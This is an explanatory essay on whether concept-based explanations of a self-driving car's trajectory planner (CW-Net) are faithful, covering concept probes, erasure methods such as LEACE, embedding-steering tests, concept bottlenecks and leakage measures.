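The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would reject the parallel design for a car. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and we could use it instead. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't fully trust either the explanation or the model. Rudin recommends building models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She thinks engineers often exaggerate the resulting loss of accuracy, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features.

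Rudin's 90% example concerns explanations that imitate a model's output, so an engineer can count how often the two disagree. A parallel concept head doesn't predict what the planner will do, so there are no such disagreements to count and its unfaithful readings would go unnoticed. In that respect, her objection is stronger against a parallel head than against the methods she had in mind. Her remark about meaningful features is also relevant, because this planner works from a symbolic description of the scene. But that doesn't mean anyone can write an understandable rule for ranking 146 paths through traffic, and a company with a working planner may not want to wait for one.

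The usual reply is that a reading can be useful as a hypothesis, even if it isn't a proven explanation. Kenny told MIT News that real-time readings let people "test the system during deployment". Suppose an engineer can think of ten possible causes of a strange stop, and each takes an hour to test on the track. Testing them in random order would take her 5.5 hours on average. If the head's reading is right half the time and she tests that cause first, the average falls to 3.5 hours. She loses one hour when the reading is wrong.

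Unlike an engineer, a driver using the same classifier head can't stage a test in traffic, so if she acts on its readings, she will act on the wrong cause half the time. Rudin's objection therefore applies more strongly to a display for drivers than to a tool for engineers.

The University of Cambridge lecture warns that explanations are prone to confirmation bias. An engineer who has just read "approaching stopped vehicle" may count every later stop as support for that explanation. It would help to write down beforehand which result would count against the hypothesis. In track tests, it can be hard to stage one concept without others that normally accompany it, such as a waiting vehicle without anything resembling a junction. An engineer can also try to change only the concept's representation in the network's embedding, then check whether the car still stops.

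## How can one test whether the planner uses a concept?

An engineer who has the planner's weights can change an embedding, rerun the reward layer, and see whether the planner still picks the same trajectory. She can do this on recorded scenes, without a track or driver. She can nudge the embedding towards a concept, remove the concept, or push the embedding until the concept head's output changes.

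### Nudging the embedding

Let v be the direction of a concept in the embedding space, scaled to length 1. If the head is linear, v can simply be its weights for that concept. The sensitivity of candidate i's reward to the concept is the derivative of the reward along v:

Sᵢ = v · ∇R(zᵢ)

Here ∇R(zᵢ) lists how fast the reward changes with each number in the embedding. A positive Sᵢ means a little more of the concept would raise the reward. The calculation takes little compute because one backward pass through R gives the derivatives for all 146 candidates.

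Kim and colleagues' test with stripes and zebras, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses the same kind of derivative. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive, such as 0.9 for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures. An arbitrary direction can also get a high score by luck, so the test compares the concept with random images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives, which gives more weight to strong effects. It also shows that an attacker can make an irrelevant concept look important in such tests by subtly altering the concept's example pictures.

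A planner needs a different version of the test, because it compares candidates that all pass through the same reward layer. If R is linear with weights w, then Sᵢ = w · v for every candidate in every scene. In the planner with two numbers, the derivative is 1 whether the concept adds the same amount to both candidates' rewards or decides between them. So a derivative of zero shows that a linear reward layer doesn't use the concept, but a large derivative doesn't show that the concept ever affected a choice.

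For a linear R, the useful quantity is the concept's contribution to the gap between the chosen candidate a and an alternative b:

(w · v) × (v · zₐ − v · z_b)

This multiplies the sensitivity by the difference in how much of the concept each candidate has.

If R has several layers, a derivative of zero proves little, because it describes only very small changes. Suppose R subtracts a penalty once the concept value passes 0.5. At a value of 0.3 the derivative is zero, but at 0.9 the penalty could change the planner's choice. The engineer has to make larger edits to find such effects.

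### Removing the concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to delete the embedding's component along v:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − (v · zᵢ)v

The engineer does this for every candidate and runs R again. If the planner nearly always makes the same choice, it didn't need that component.

However, a new classifier trained on the edited embeddings may still recover the concept from other numbers. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the direction it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear classifier could find the property. They then measured how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. Removing dozens of directions can damage a network whatever they represent, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. They found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that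 BERT used the property for its predictions.

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaces the repeated training with a formula. For a yes-or-no concept, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if embeddings with the concept and embeddings without it have the same average. LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

z′ = z − Σ^(½) P Σ^(−½) (z − μ)

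Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place. Read from right to left, the formula centres the embedding, rescales it so that all directions vary equally, uses P to pick out the part correlated with the concept, scales that part back, and subtracts it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no concept LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, so it should do less damage to unrelated information than the repeated method.

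A variant called Oracle LEACE uses the true concept label c of each example and can make an even smaller edit. For a yes-or-no concept that applies to a share p of examples, its formula reduces to

z′ = z − (m₁ − m₀)(c − p),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings with and without the concept. If p is 0.1 and the averages differ by (0.5, 2), every embedding with the label loses (0.45, 1.8), and every embedding without it gains (0.05, 0.2).

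This variant would be poorly suited to a planner whose labels describe whole scenes. All 146 candidates in a scene would have the same label, so the formula would subtract the same vector from each embedding. With a linear R, all the rewards would change by the same amount and the planner's choice could not change, even if it relied heavily on the concept. The standard formula doesn't have this problem, because the size of its edit depends on each candidate's embedding.

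Erasure can also make an unused concept look used. Scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead probably differ from other scenes in the car's speed, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the presence of a junction. The difference between the two averages includes all of these, so erasing it removes some of the planner's information about each. If the planner then stops choosing to brake, it may be because it lost information about distance rather than about the stopped vehicle. The engineer can reduce this problem by fitting the eraser to pairs of scenes with similar speeds and distances but different labels.

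SPLINCE, a newer eraser, is meant to limit this damage in another way. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), it must remove the linear trace of the concept and preserve the covariance between the embedding and the task label. This suits someone who wants to delete a sensitive attribute and keep a useful model, but it could defeat the purpose of a test. If the task label is the planner's own choice, the eraser is designed to preserve the relationship that the test is supposed to break.

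The planner may still use a concept even if erasing it changes nothing, because LEACE only guarantees that linear classifiers fail by the usual measures of loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still help rank examples by the concept when its average is the same with and without the concept. Suppose that after erasure a score is always 0 without a stopped vehicle, while with one it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, yet the scene with the stopped vehicle scores higher in 90% of comparisons. A planner chooses by ranking, and a reward network with several layers can use more complicated traces of the concept than this one.

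### Writing in a different concept

In steering, the engineer decides what the concept head should report and looks for an embedding that produces that report. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a general recipe. They train a probe C on a finished network's embeddings, choose the desired concept values c′, and search for a new embedding z′ that minimises

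λ L(C(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The loss L is small when the probe's output is close to the desired values, d measures the distance from the original embedding, and λ sets the weight of L relative to d. The researchers then feed z′ to the rest of the network and record the new output.

For a linear head and ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest edit has a simple form. If u is the head's weight vector for the concept, ℓ its present logit and ℓ* the desired one, then

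z′ = z + [(ℓ* − ℓ) / ‖u‖²] u.

Suppose the three earlier candidates start with the rewards the original planner gave them, and the engineer steers the parallel head's reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" to 5% for all three. Suppose also that R is linear and that lowering the logit by 1 in this way lowers the reward by 0.8.

| Candidate | Reward | Reading | Change in logit | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
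| Stop | 1.2 | 35% | −2.33 | −0.66 |
| Creep forward | 0.7 | 20% | −1.56 | −0.55 |
| Swing out | −0.3 | 10% | −0.75 | −0.90 |

The car would now creep forward, so in this scene the planner stopped because of whatever the head was reading. If each unit were worth only 0.4, the new rewards would be 0.27, 0.08 and −0.60, and the car would still stop, but the gap between stopping and creeping would shrink from 0.5 to 0.19. Recording the gaps as well as the choices is useful because a concept that doesn't change the choice in this scene may change it in one where the gap is smaller to begin with.

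Laguna and colleagues tried the recipe on classifiers to see whether predictions improved when the edit inserted the true concept values. Predictions improved for a network that identified animals in photographs, with 85 attributes as the concepts. They did not improve for networks that detected abnormal findings in chest x-rays, and the researchers suggest that these networks may not rely strongly on the tested concepts.

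We could not have predicted this from the accuracy of the probes. Linear probes recovered the x-ray concepts with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.743. The average was slightly lower on a set of artificial data, at 0.716, yet writing in the true concepts could improve predictions there. The comparison is rough because the x-ray concepts were much rarer, but we would expect this kind of mismatch if a planner sometimes does not use concepts that a probe can read.

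A lack of improvement doesn't necessarily mean the concept is unused, though, because an edit might change many outputs, half for the better and half for the worse. An engineer testing a planner should therefore count changed choices before asking whether they are better. Laguna and colleagues also retrained the later layers of the x-ray network to respond to edits, and the interventions then worked. Retraining is useful for a doctor who wants to correct a model, but it wouldn't show whether a frozen planner uses a concept, since the retrained layers would belong to a new planner.

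### When the edit is the problem

The reward layer learned from embeddings that real scenes produced. A large edit can create an embedding that no scene would produce, and R may then respond in ways unrelated to how it normally treats the concept. Erasure can do this too. If every real embedding has a value between 4 and 6 along v, setting it to 0 changes the embedding far more than setting it to the average of 5.

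One precaution is to measure distance in units of how much real embeddings vary in each direction, so that the search avoids moves the data never make. The engineer can also check how far each edited embedding lies from its nearest real neighbour, and discard the edit if real embeddings are rarely that isolated. A third is to borrow values. She finds a similar scene without the concept, z̃, and copies only its component along v:

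z′ = z + [v · (z̃ − z)] v

The new value is then one that occurs in real driving, though it may still clash with the rest of the embedding.

A multilayer head raises another difficulty because it has no single concept direction. The change that most increases its reading for "close to cyclist" in one scene may do little in the next. The steering recipe still works, since a computer can search for z′ with any head, but many different embeddings may satisfy it. Some may exploit a quirk of the head and change its output without changing anything the planner would treat as a cyclist, just as altering a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. If R doesn't react to such an edit, the engineer has learned about the head and not about the planner. Still, on the animal photographs, Laguna and colleagues found that editing through a nonlinear probe improved the predictions more than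 editing through a linear one.

Editing zᵢ also tests only the last step, so it misses any earlier use of the concept by the encoder E. To catch this, the engineer can edit the scene embedding h instead and rerun both E and R. One edit to h then reaches all 146 candidates, and each can respond differently. A concept that matters at h but not at zᵢ influences the planner, but a head attached at zᵢ may be detecting a copy of it that the planner no longer uses.

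### A protocol for a planner that ranks trajectories

An engineer could use the following procedure to test whether the planner uses the concept that a linear head reports as "approaching stopped vehicle".

1. Collect recorded scenes that played no part in training the planner or the head, and keep those in which the head gives the chosen trajectory a high reading.
2. Write down the expected result. Here, lowering the reading should make the planner switch from stopping to driving on more often than the reverse.
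3. In each scene, steer the embeddings of all 146 candidates to the same low reading, run R again, and note which candidate now ranks first.
4. Repeat this with many random directions, using edits of the same size.
5. Do the reverse in scenes with a low reading, raising it to see whether the planner begins to stop.

The test should edit every candidate. If only the chosen one were edited, its reward might fall below the others simply because no other embedding had been disturbed. The edits should also bring all candidates to the same classifier reading instead of subtracting the same vector from each, since a uniform shift would not change which candidate is chosen if R is linear.

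The basic result is the share of scenes in which the choice changes. With N scenes, and k and k′ for the candidates that rank first before and after the edit,

F(v) = (number of scenes where k′ ≠ k) / N.

Some of these changes will be swaps between nearly identical paths, so the engineer should report separately how often the planner switched from stopping to driving and how often it switched from driving to stopping. She should measure both from the planner's output, not from what the car did. MIT News reports that in the cyclist test, the planner chose a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over.

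In an invented example, lowering the classifier's reading in 1,000 scenes changes 120 of the planner's choices, including 105 from stopping to driving on and 5 the other way. If edits in 200 random directions change 15 choices on average and never more than 30, the result is very unlikely to be luck, and most of the choices changed in the way predicted. If the 120 changes had split evenly between stopping and driving on, the edit would probably have scrambled the embedding. If the random edits had also changed about 120 choices, the test would have shown only that the planner is fragile.

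Uniformly random directions can make this comparison too easy. In an embedding of 100 numbers, such a direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the weights of R, so it barely affects the rewards. Almost any direction in which real embeddings vary would beat it. A stricter control is the difference between the embeddings of two randomly chosen real scenes, or the direction of an unrelated concept, scaled to the same size. The number of concepts also matters, because if the engineer tests 20 and accepts any that beats 95% of the random directions, she should expect about one false success.

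A positive result shows that R uses the quantity the head reads. The head's name for that quantity may still be wrong, since the quantity could actually be "junction ahead". The result also doesn't apply to every scene, because a concept that determines 12% of choices leaves the other 88% unchanged. The engineer can, however, run the test on a single puzzling stop. The embeddings are already in the log and only R has to run again, so she can find out within seconds whether that stop depended on the reading. If the reward layer is fast enough, the same check could run in the car, and the display could show a concept only when changing it would have changed the choice.

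### Has anyone tested CW-Net this way?

Kenny and colleagues' November 2024 text reports no such test for the parallel variant. MIT News's account of the *Nature* version describes only the in-path module and mentions no experiment in which the researchers edited embeddings. It is therefore an open question whether the planner in Motional's car uses the concepts that the parallel head reads. Someone with the weights and a few thousand logged scenes could answer it without driving the car.

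The closest published experiment is on the in-path design. Rountree and colleagues trained networks with CW-Net's architecture on two simulated tasks, controlling a pursuing aircraft and driving a car in a racing game. They swapped concept values between similar test inputs with different labels, passed the mixed values to the final layer, and measured how much the output changed. They then calculated what share of the change came from concepts that the labels marked as present.

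| Task | Concepts present | Concept accuracy | Share of effect from present concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2 of 4 | 91.2% and 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Racing game | 1 of 3 | 90.0% | 33.1% |

(The aircraft task has two accuracy figures because its concepts form two pairs.) These shares are about what we would get if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. The networks predicted their concepts well, but the concept with the high reading had no special role in producing the output.

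Rountree and colleagues assume that a concept marked absent should have no effect, but absence can be a good reason for an action. A driver may overtake because there is no cyclist. When exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies, low values for two of them carry the same information as a high value for the third, so a network could rely on either. The result therefore does not show that the explanations were worthless. It is a more serious problem for a display that shows only the concepts with high readings, because viewers will assume that those are the ones that affect the plan.

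The same group's own system gives another reason to test use separately from accuracy. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels for the aircraft task, concept accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%, but the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%.

None of this carries over directly to a parallel head, because the engineer has to edit the embedding, which encodes the concept along with everything else the planner represents.

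### Agents that plan

Research on game-playing agents has gone further, though early studies mostly read concepts without changing them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) studied a network that learned chess through self-play. It trained linear probes at different layers and stages of training to predict concepts that human players use, such as king safety and threats. Many of these became readable as training went on. The study also predicted the network's own evaluation of a position from a small set of concepts, and found that the number and value of the pieces became important early, while subtler factors gained weight later. This comes closer than probing to testing whether the network uses a concept, but the evidence is still correlational, because a player with more pieces usually has other advantages too, and the network might have been responding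 to those.

Lovering and colleagues (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied another AlphaZero-type agent, which played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The behavioural tests used positions in which an agent that understood a concept would play a particular move. They found that the agent's search discovered concepts before its network encoded them. The final layers best encoded concepts about the immediate endgame, while the middle layers best encoded those about long-term plans. If a driving planner is similar, a head just before the reward layer may miss the concepts with the longest horizon. An agent that passes both tests has the concept in its embeddings and behaves as if it understood it, but neither test shows that the behaviour depends on the representation that the probe reads.

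Bush and colleagues made that connection in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had learned by trial and reward, without a built-in planning procedure.

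Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two concepts for every square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each concept had five possible values, the four directions and "never". Together, the predictions formed a map of what the agent was going to do, and the researchers could watch this map develop over the agent's internal computation steps.

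They then wrote plans into the agent by adding the probes' vectors for the desired directions to its internal state at chosen squares. In levels designed with a short and a long route, these edits could make the agent take the long route, which it would normally avoid. Steering the agent to a predicted outcome is much stronger evidence than a change in average score, because random damage is unlikely to make an agent follow a particular detour. The paper's appendices extend the investigation to other sizes of the agent, another network architecture and another game, Mini Pacman.

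The Sokoban result is encouraging for cars but not a close match. Its concepts describe the agent's own future movements, and an agent that plans has to use its plan, whereas "close to cyclist" describes the surroundings. The nearest equivalent in a car would be a concept such as "about to stop", which is one of those the driver needs least.

Research on robots has also begun to distinguish between reading a concept from a model and showing that the model uses it. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one such model, OpenVLA, as it picked up and placed objects in simulation. The probes recovered the state of the objects and of the robot's action with accuracies above 0.90 in most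 layers. OpenVLA is therefore a good candidate for a parallel head, which could report that the robot is holding the bowl, but high accuracy alone doesn't show whether the robot's movements depend on that information.

Häon and colleagues (2025) edited such models in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. In OpenVLA and a second model, π0, they found components whose output corresponded to words such as "fast" or "up", and strengthened these components while the robot was moving. The robots' movements changed accordingly, in simulation and on a physical arm. The researchers needed no concept labels to find the components because these models were built from language models and still have a vocabulary. A planner that ranks 146 trajectories has no vocabulary, so its engineers would have to rely on labelled scenes and a head trained on them.

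Speed and direction are also properties of the movement itself, like the routes in Sokoban. Successful edits show that some networks use some of the concepts that people can read in them, and that the tests can detect such use. They don't show how often concepts pass these tests, so a company can't assume that its own will. A planner whose output changes as predicted when an engineer edits "slow" could still not use "close to cyclist", so each concept on the display needs its own test.

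## Is a bottleneck's explanation faithful by construction?

A bottleneck seems to make these tests unnecessary. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations of CW-Net's in-path version causally faithful because the new reward layer R′ receives only the concept values. In Infobae's Spanish-language news report *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento detrás de las* (2026), Kenny claims only that this design offers certain guarantees about the explanations' validity. Tomov goes further, claiming that whenever the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking.

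### What the architecture guarantees

A bottleneck guarantees that two candidates with the same concept values get the same reward. If the road changes but every candidate's concept values stay the same, so does the ranking. An engineer who has logged the values for all 146 candidates can recompute the choice exactly, and can rerun R′ with other values to see what the choice would have been. She could do neither with the readings of a parallel head.

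But the proof doesn't use the concepts' names. It would still hold if someone swapped two labels on the screen, so that the value trained as "close to cyclist" appeared as "slow". It would also hold for the bottlenecks that Schmalwasser and colleagues built from random directions. The architecture guarantees that the numbers in the concept layer determine the ranking, but whether the number labeled ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") represents that concept depends on how well the training worked.

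The guarantee also covers only the choice among the trajectory generator's candidates. Kenny and colleagues mention a fourth road event, omitted from their results, where ASV was active but the generator had caused the braking. This can happen when every candidate slows the car. The car then slows whatever the concept values are, and R′ only determines how. Tomov's claim is then false, even though every reward depended on the concepts alone. A display could guard against this by checking whether any candidate would have kept the car moving, and showing a different message if none would have.

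### Information that the name doesn't cover

The main reason a concept's name might not accurately describe its value is leakage, where the value carries information that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. drew attention to the problem in 2021, and Havasi et al. proposed remedies in 2022. Leakage is possible because a concept value is usually a continuous number, which can carry more information than the yes-or-no label used to train it.

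Suppose two candidates both take the car past a parked van, so both have the label CLOSE ("close to another vehicle"). One brakes gently and the other firmly, and the original planner prefers firm braking here. The classifier C gives CLOSE a value of 0.61 for the gentle candidate and 0.83 for the firm one. Both values are above the cut-off of 0.5, so C labels both candidates correctly. R′ gives CLOSE a positive weight, so the firm candidate wins. The driver sees "close to another vehicle: 83%" and concludes that the car braked firmly because a vehicle was close, although a vehicle was close in both cases. The firm candidate won because its value was 0.22 higher, and in this example that difference stands for how firmly the car would brake, which the display doesn't show.

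Joint training encourages C to produce such differences. If R′ multiplies CLOSE by 10, the difference of 0.22 becomes a reward gap of 2.2. Between these two candidates, the probability of the original planner's choice rises from 50% to 90%, and the planner loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The concept loss counteracts this, because the label for the gentle candidate is also 1 and a value of 0.61 is further from it. With ordinary binary cross-entropy, the lower value adds 0.31 to the concept loss. With focal loss and γ set to 2, it adds only 0.07, because focal loss hardly penalises a reading that is already on the right side. Focal loss, which was meant to help with rare concepts, therefore also weakens the penalty on leakage. Unless training penalises large weights, the two values could lie much closer together, since multiplying a difference of 0.01 by 220 has the same effect.

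CW-Net leaves more room for this than the example suggests. In the November 2024 text, R′ receives the classifier's logits, while the screen shows percentages. Readings of 99.0% and 99.9% look nearly the same to a driver, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, as far apart as those for 50% and 91%.

Not all variation above the cut-off is leakage. If the candidate with 0.83 would pass nearer to the van than the one with 0.61, its higher value fits the meaning of "close". An engineer can measure each candidate's distance from the nearest vehicle and check how well the CLOSE values track it. If candidates at equal distances get clearly different values, she can look for what else the values vary with.

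Leakage also undermines one of the main advantages of a bottleneck, that a person can improve a decision by correcting a wrong concept. In the example, someone who knew that both candidates were close might set both values to 1. Both values would then be correct, but R′ could no longer distinguish gentle braking from firm braking.

### Measuring leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that compares a predicted concept with its true label. It relies on mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a tells us about b. If cᵢ is the true label of concept i, ĉᵢ the value the network predicts, and y the correct output, the concept-task leakage is

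CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain we are about it beforehand. Suppose the original planner chooses gentle and firm braking equally often, so H(y) is 1 bit. The label CLOSE applies to both, so knowing it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the choice. The leakage is 1 if we can always infer the planner's choice from the predicted value, which then provides the full 1 bit of information, and 0 if the value varies for reasons unrelated to the choice.

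A second measure, inter-concept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

The measure is positive if two predicted values are more strongly related than their labels are. CLOSE and ASV should be related, because a stopped vehicle just ahead is also close, but their predicted values shouldn't be more strongly related than their labels.

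Moreau and colleagues applied both measures to bottlenecks that sort news articles, each with a picture, into categories. They gave the concepts a weight of 1 in the joint loss, much as in CW-Net. One such network reached 98.1% accuracy, close to the 98.5% of a network with no bottleneck. The concepts it predicted poorly leaked significantly more information about the category than those it predicted moderately well or very well. Concepts with more of one kind of leakage also tended to have more of the other.

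That pattern is a bad sign for CW-Net, where the concepts had a mean F1 of 0.31. It doesn't prove that CW-Net leaks, because the finding is a correlation and the news concepts were general themes that a language model had suggested and other models had scored. But it suggests that we shouldn't treat concept accuracy and a bottleneck's faithfulness as separate problems. If C cannot find a concept in the embedding, the value for that concept carries little information about it, and training on the planner loss can make the value encode something else.

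Neither measure detects all leakage. Concept-task leakage compares only amounts of information, so the score is 0 if a predicted value loses some of the label's information and gains an equal amount of other information. It also treats each concept separately and can miss information that only appears when R′ combines several values. For a planner, an engineer would also need to subtract each scene's average from the concept values before measuring what they reveal about the choice, because R′ compares candidates within one scene. Otherwise, differences between scenes could hide the differences between candidates within a scene.

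### How much of the choice could the labels explain?

A rougher check is possible with CW-Net's figures. R′ and the original planner rank the same candidate first about 94% of the time. In the first of the two datasets, the eight labels include three for steering and two for speed. Suppose each candidate has exactly one steering label and one speed label, and the other three labels describe the scene and are the same for every candidate. The labels then divide the 146 candidates into at most 3 × 2 = 6 groups, which average at least 24 candidates each.

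If R′ depended only on the labels, all the candidates in a group would get the same reward, and the choice within the best group would be random. With two candidates in that group, the chance of matching the original planner would be 50%, and with more it would be lower. To reach 94% overall, the original planner's choice would have to be alone in its group in at least 88% of scenes, since 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. That is very unlikely with 146 candidates in six groups. Even if the other three labels also varied between candidates, there would be at most 48 groups, or about three candidates per group.

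The real-valued logits therefore probably determine much more of the choice than the labels could. Kenny and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is inferred from their figures. The inference is weaker if software breaks ties by taking the first candidate on the list and the original planner often prefers that candidate, because the agreement could then be higher than random picking would give.

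An engineer could settle the question by replacing each logit with one of two values, such as the average logit for "yes" readings and the average for "no" readings, then running R′ and measuring its agreement with the original planner again. For steering and speed, only the highest reading in each group would count as a "yes". R′ was not trained on rounded values, so she should also retrain it on them. Otherwise, a drop in agreement might only mean that the inputs differed from its training data. If agreement stayed near 94%, the yes-or-no concepts would be enough to explain the choices. If it fell to 20%, most choices would depend on gradations that the labels don't describe.

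Those gradations might still mean what their names suggest. To test this, she could replace the CLOSE values with values calculated from each candidate's actual distance to the nearest vehicle, then retrain R′ again. If the agreement recovered, the original CLOSE values might have served as a measure of closeness, and the explanation would only need to be displayed more precisely. If it didn't, she would have good reason to suspect leakage.

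### Remedies

The strictest remedy is Koh and colleagues' independent training, which keeps leakage low but lowers performance, according to Moreau and colleagues. In CW-Net it would probably fail outright, because the true labels divide the candidates into only six groups, and a reward layer trained on them couldn't learn to choose within a group. An engineer would first need labels that describe each trajectory in more detail, such as its distance from the nearest vehicle.

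Moreau and colleagues keep joint training and change the loss. Their system, f-CBM, adds a penalty equal to the square of the leakage before any cut-off at zero:

L_leak = ([I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))²

Because of the square, the penalty also grows if a predicted concept contains less information about the output than its label does. The system estimates the mutual information with smooth curves fitted to the data, since sorting the values into bins would provide no gradient for training.

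Moreau and colleagues also replace the linear final layer with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A linear layer can only multiply each concept value by a fixed weight, while this network learns a curve for each concept and adds up the results. Suppose a good reward function is low when the car is very close to a vehicle, high at a moderate distance and lower again when the car is far behind. A linear layer can't express this with a single value for closeness, so joint training may distort the value until a straight line fits. With a curve, the value can keep its meaning, and an engineer can plot the curve and read it. They report that f-CBM achieves the best trade-off between task accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the systems they compared. However, their penalty has the same weaknesses as the leakage measure it is based on, so a network could satisfy it by leaking information through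 combinations of concepts.

Another approach is to add a side channel, like the residual that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, to carry the information missing from the concepts. Part of the decision then bypasses the concepts, but an engineer can measure how much. Suppose stopping scores 0.5 higher than creeping forward, with 0.4 from the concepts and 0.1 from the side channel. The display could then show that the concepts account for 80% of the difference. With leakage, all 0.5 would appear to come from the concepts. Training can also penalise the side channel so that the network uses it only when the concepts aren't enough. Moreau and colleagues describe a method for text that removes the side channel after training, which closes the bypass but also removes any benefit it gave the final decision.

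The calculation of 80% resembles the one in FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, where the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score. Exact contributions would improve CW-Net's display, because a driver could see how much CLOSE added to the winning margin instead of how strongly it was present. But if CLOSE also contained information about braking, its contribution would include the effect of that information, so the concept's name would still be misleading even though the sum was correct.

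Some designers also arrange a bottleneck's concepts in a causal graph, as DiConStruct does for its explanations. This can help engineers predict how the planner would respond to a different scene. If an engineer sets ASV to zero but leaves CLOSE high, she describes a scene where the vehicle just ahead isn't stopped. To find out what the planner would do if the vehicle were gone, she has to change both values. A graph can make the second change automatically, and can also limit which concepts may influence which decisions. But someone has to draw the graph or infer it from data, and it would give wrong answers if its values were badly named. Changing concept values is also no substitute for removing the vehicle and driving past again.

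### A bottleneck without leakage, or names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) removes graded values from the bottleneck. Pravetz froze an agent that had learned to play Go on a small board, collected its embeddings of many positions, and sorted them into 64 clusters with K-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. A new policy then chose each move using only the cluster number, which has no intermediate values that could carry extra information.

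To test whether these clusters affected play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each position's cluster with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. He presents this as evidence that the concepts drive the agent's behaviour. They do, but the policy has no other information about the board. The experiment measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. We would expect a similar result even if the clusters were meaningless to people, as long as the policy had learned a different response to each.

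His second experiment is more useful to someone designing a display. Whenever a chosen cluster came up, the agent made a random legal move instead of its own. Without this change, it had won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program. It still won 90.6% of games with random moves in cluster 47, which covered 33.0% of positions, but only 51.8% with random moves in cluster 16, which covered 15.4%. A concept that is often active can therefore matter much less than one that appears half as often. However, the experiment measures how much good play matters in those positions and doesn't identify which feature of them the policy responds to.

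The clusters have no names. Someone could study the positions in cluster 16 and call it "blocking", but that name would need the same checks as "approaching stopped vehicle". It also might not fit any cluster if the clustering were run again. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random starting points, the agreement between runs was 0.214, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance. A more forgiving measure gave 0.587, which he takes as a sign that the broad structure is stable.

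A faithful explanation can still be of little use, as another agent in the study shows. Its encoder put every position it met during play into the same cluster, so the new policy followed one fixed strategy. It still won 98% of its games, so GnuGo is evidently easy to exploit on a board this small. Naming the cluster would have been a faithful explanation of the agent's moves, but it would have been the same explanation for every move.

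Driving may be a poor fit for such a strict design. Pravetz tried the same method on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The original agent scored 15.1 points per life, and the version with clusters scored 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters didn't preserve. A planner also depends on speeds and distances, so rounding its concepts could make it drive much worse. That is a good reason to keep CW-Net's concepts real-valued, even though this allows leakage.

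*Prism* shows that an agent can play one small game well when every decision passes through a few discrete groups, but those groups came from the agent's own embeddings. Concepts that people choose in advance, such as "close to cyclist", have a meaning from the start but may leave out information the planner needs. So we can't infer from *Prism* whether a planner could drive on human-named concepts without leakage.

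### Whose decision does the bottleneck explain?

Even a bottleneck without leakage would explain only its own decisions, but a company may want to understand those of the original planner. The original might brake at a junction because of the junction's layout, while CW-Net brakes there because ASV is high. Ranker agreement would be perfect in that scene, but CW-Net's explanation would be wrong about the original. A company that relied on it might train the original planner on more scenes with stopped vehicles without fixing the braking.

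Joint training could even create the reading. If the original planner brakes at some spot for a reason that none of the concepts covers, R′ has to brake there too, which it can only do if the concept values favour braking. High ASV usually goes with braking, so the planner loss pushes C to raise ASV at that spot, although there is no stopped vehicle and the embedding may not resemble scenes that have one. After enough such training, a high ASV value partly means "the original planner would brake here". A driver could still use it to predict a stop, but would be wrong about the reason.

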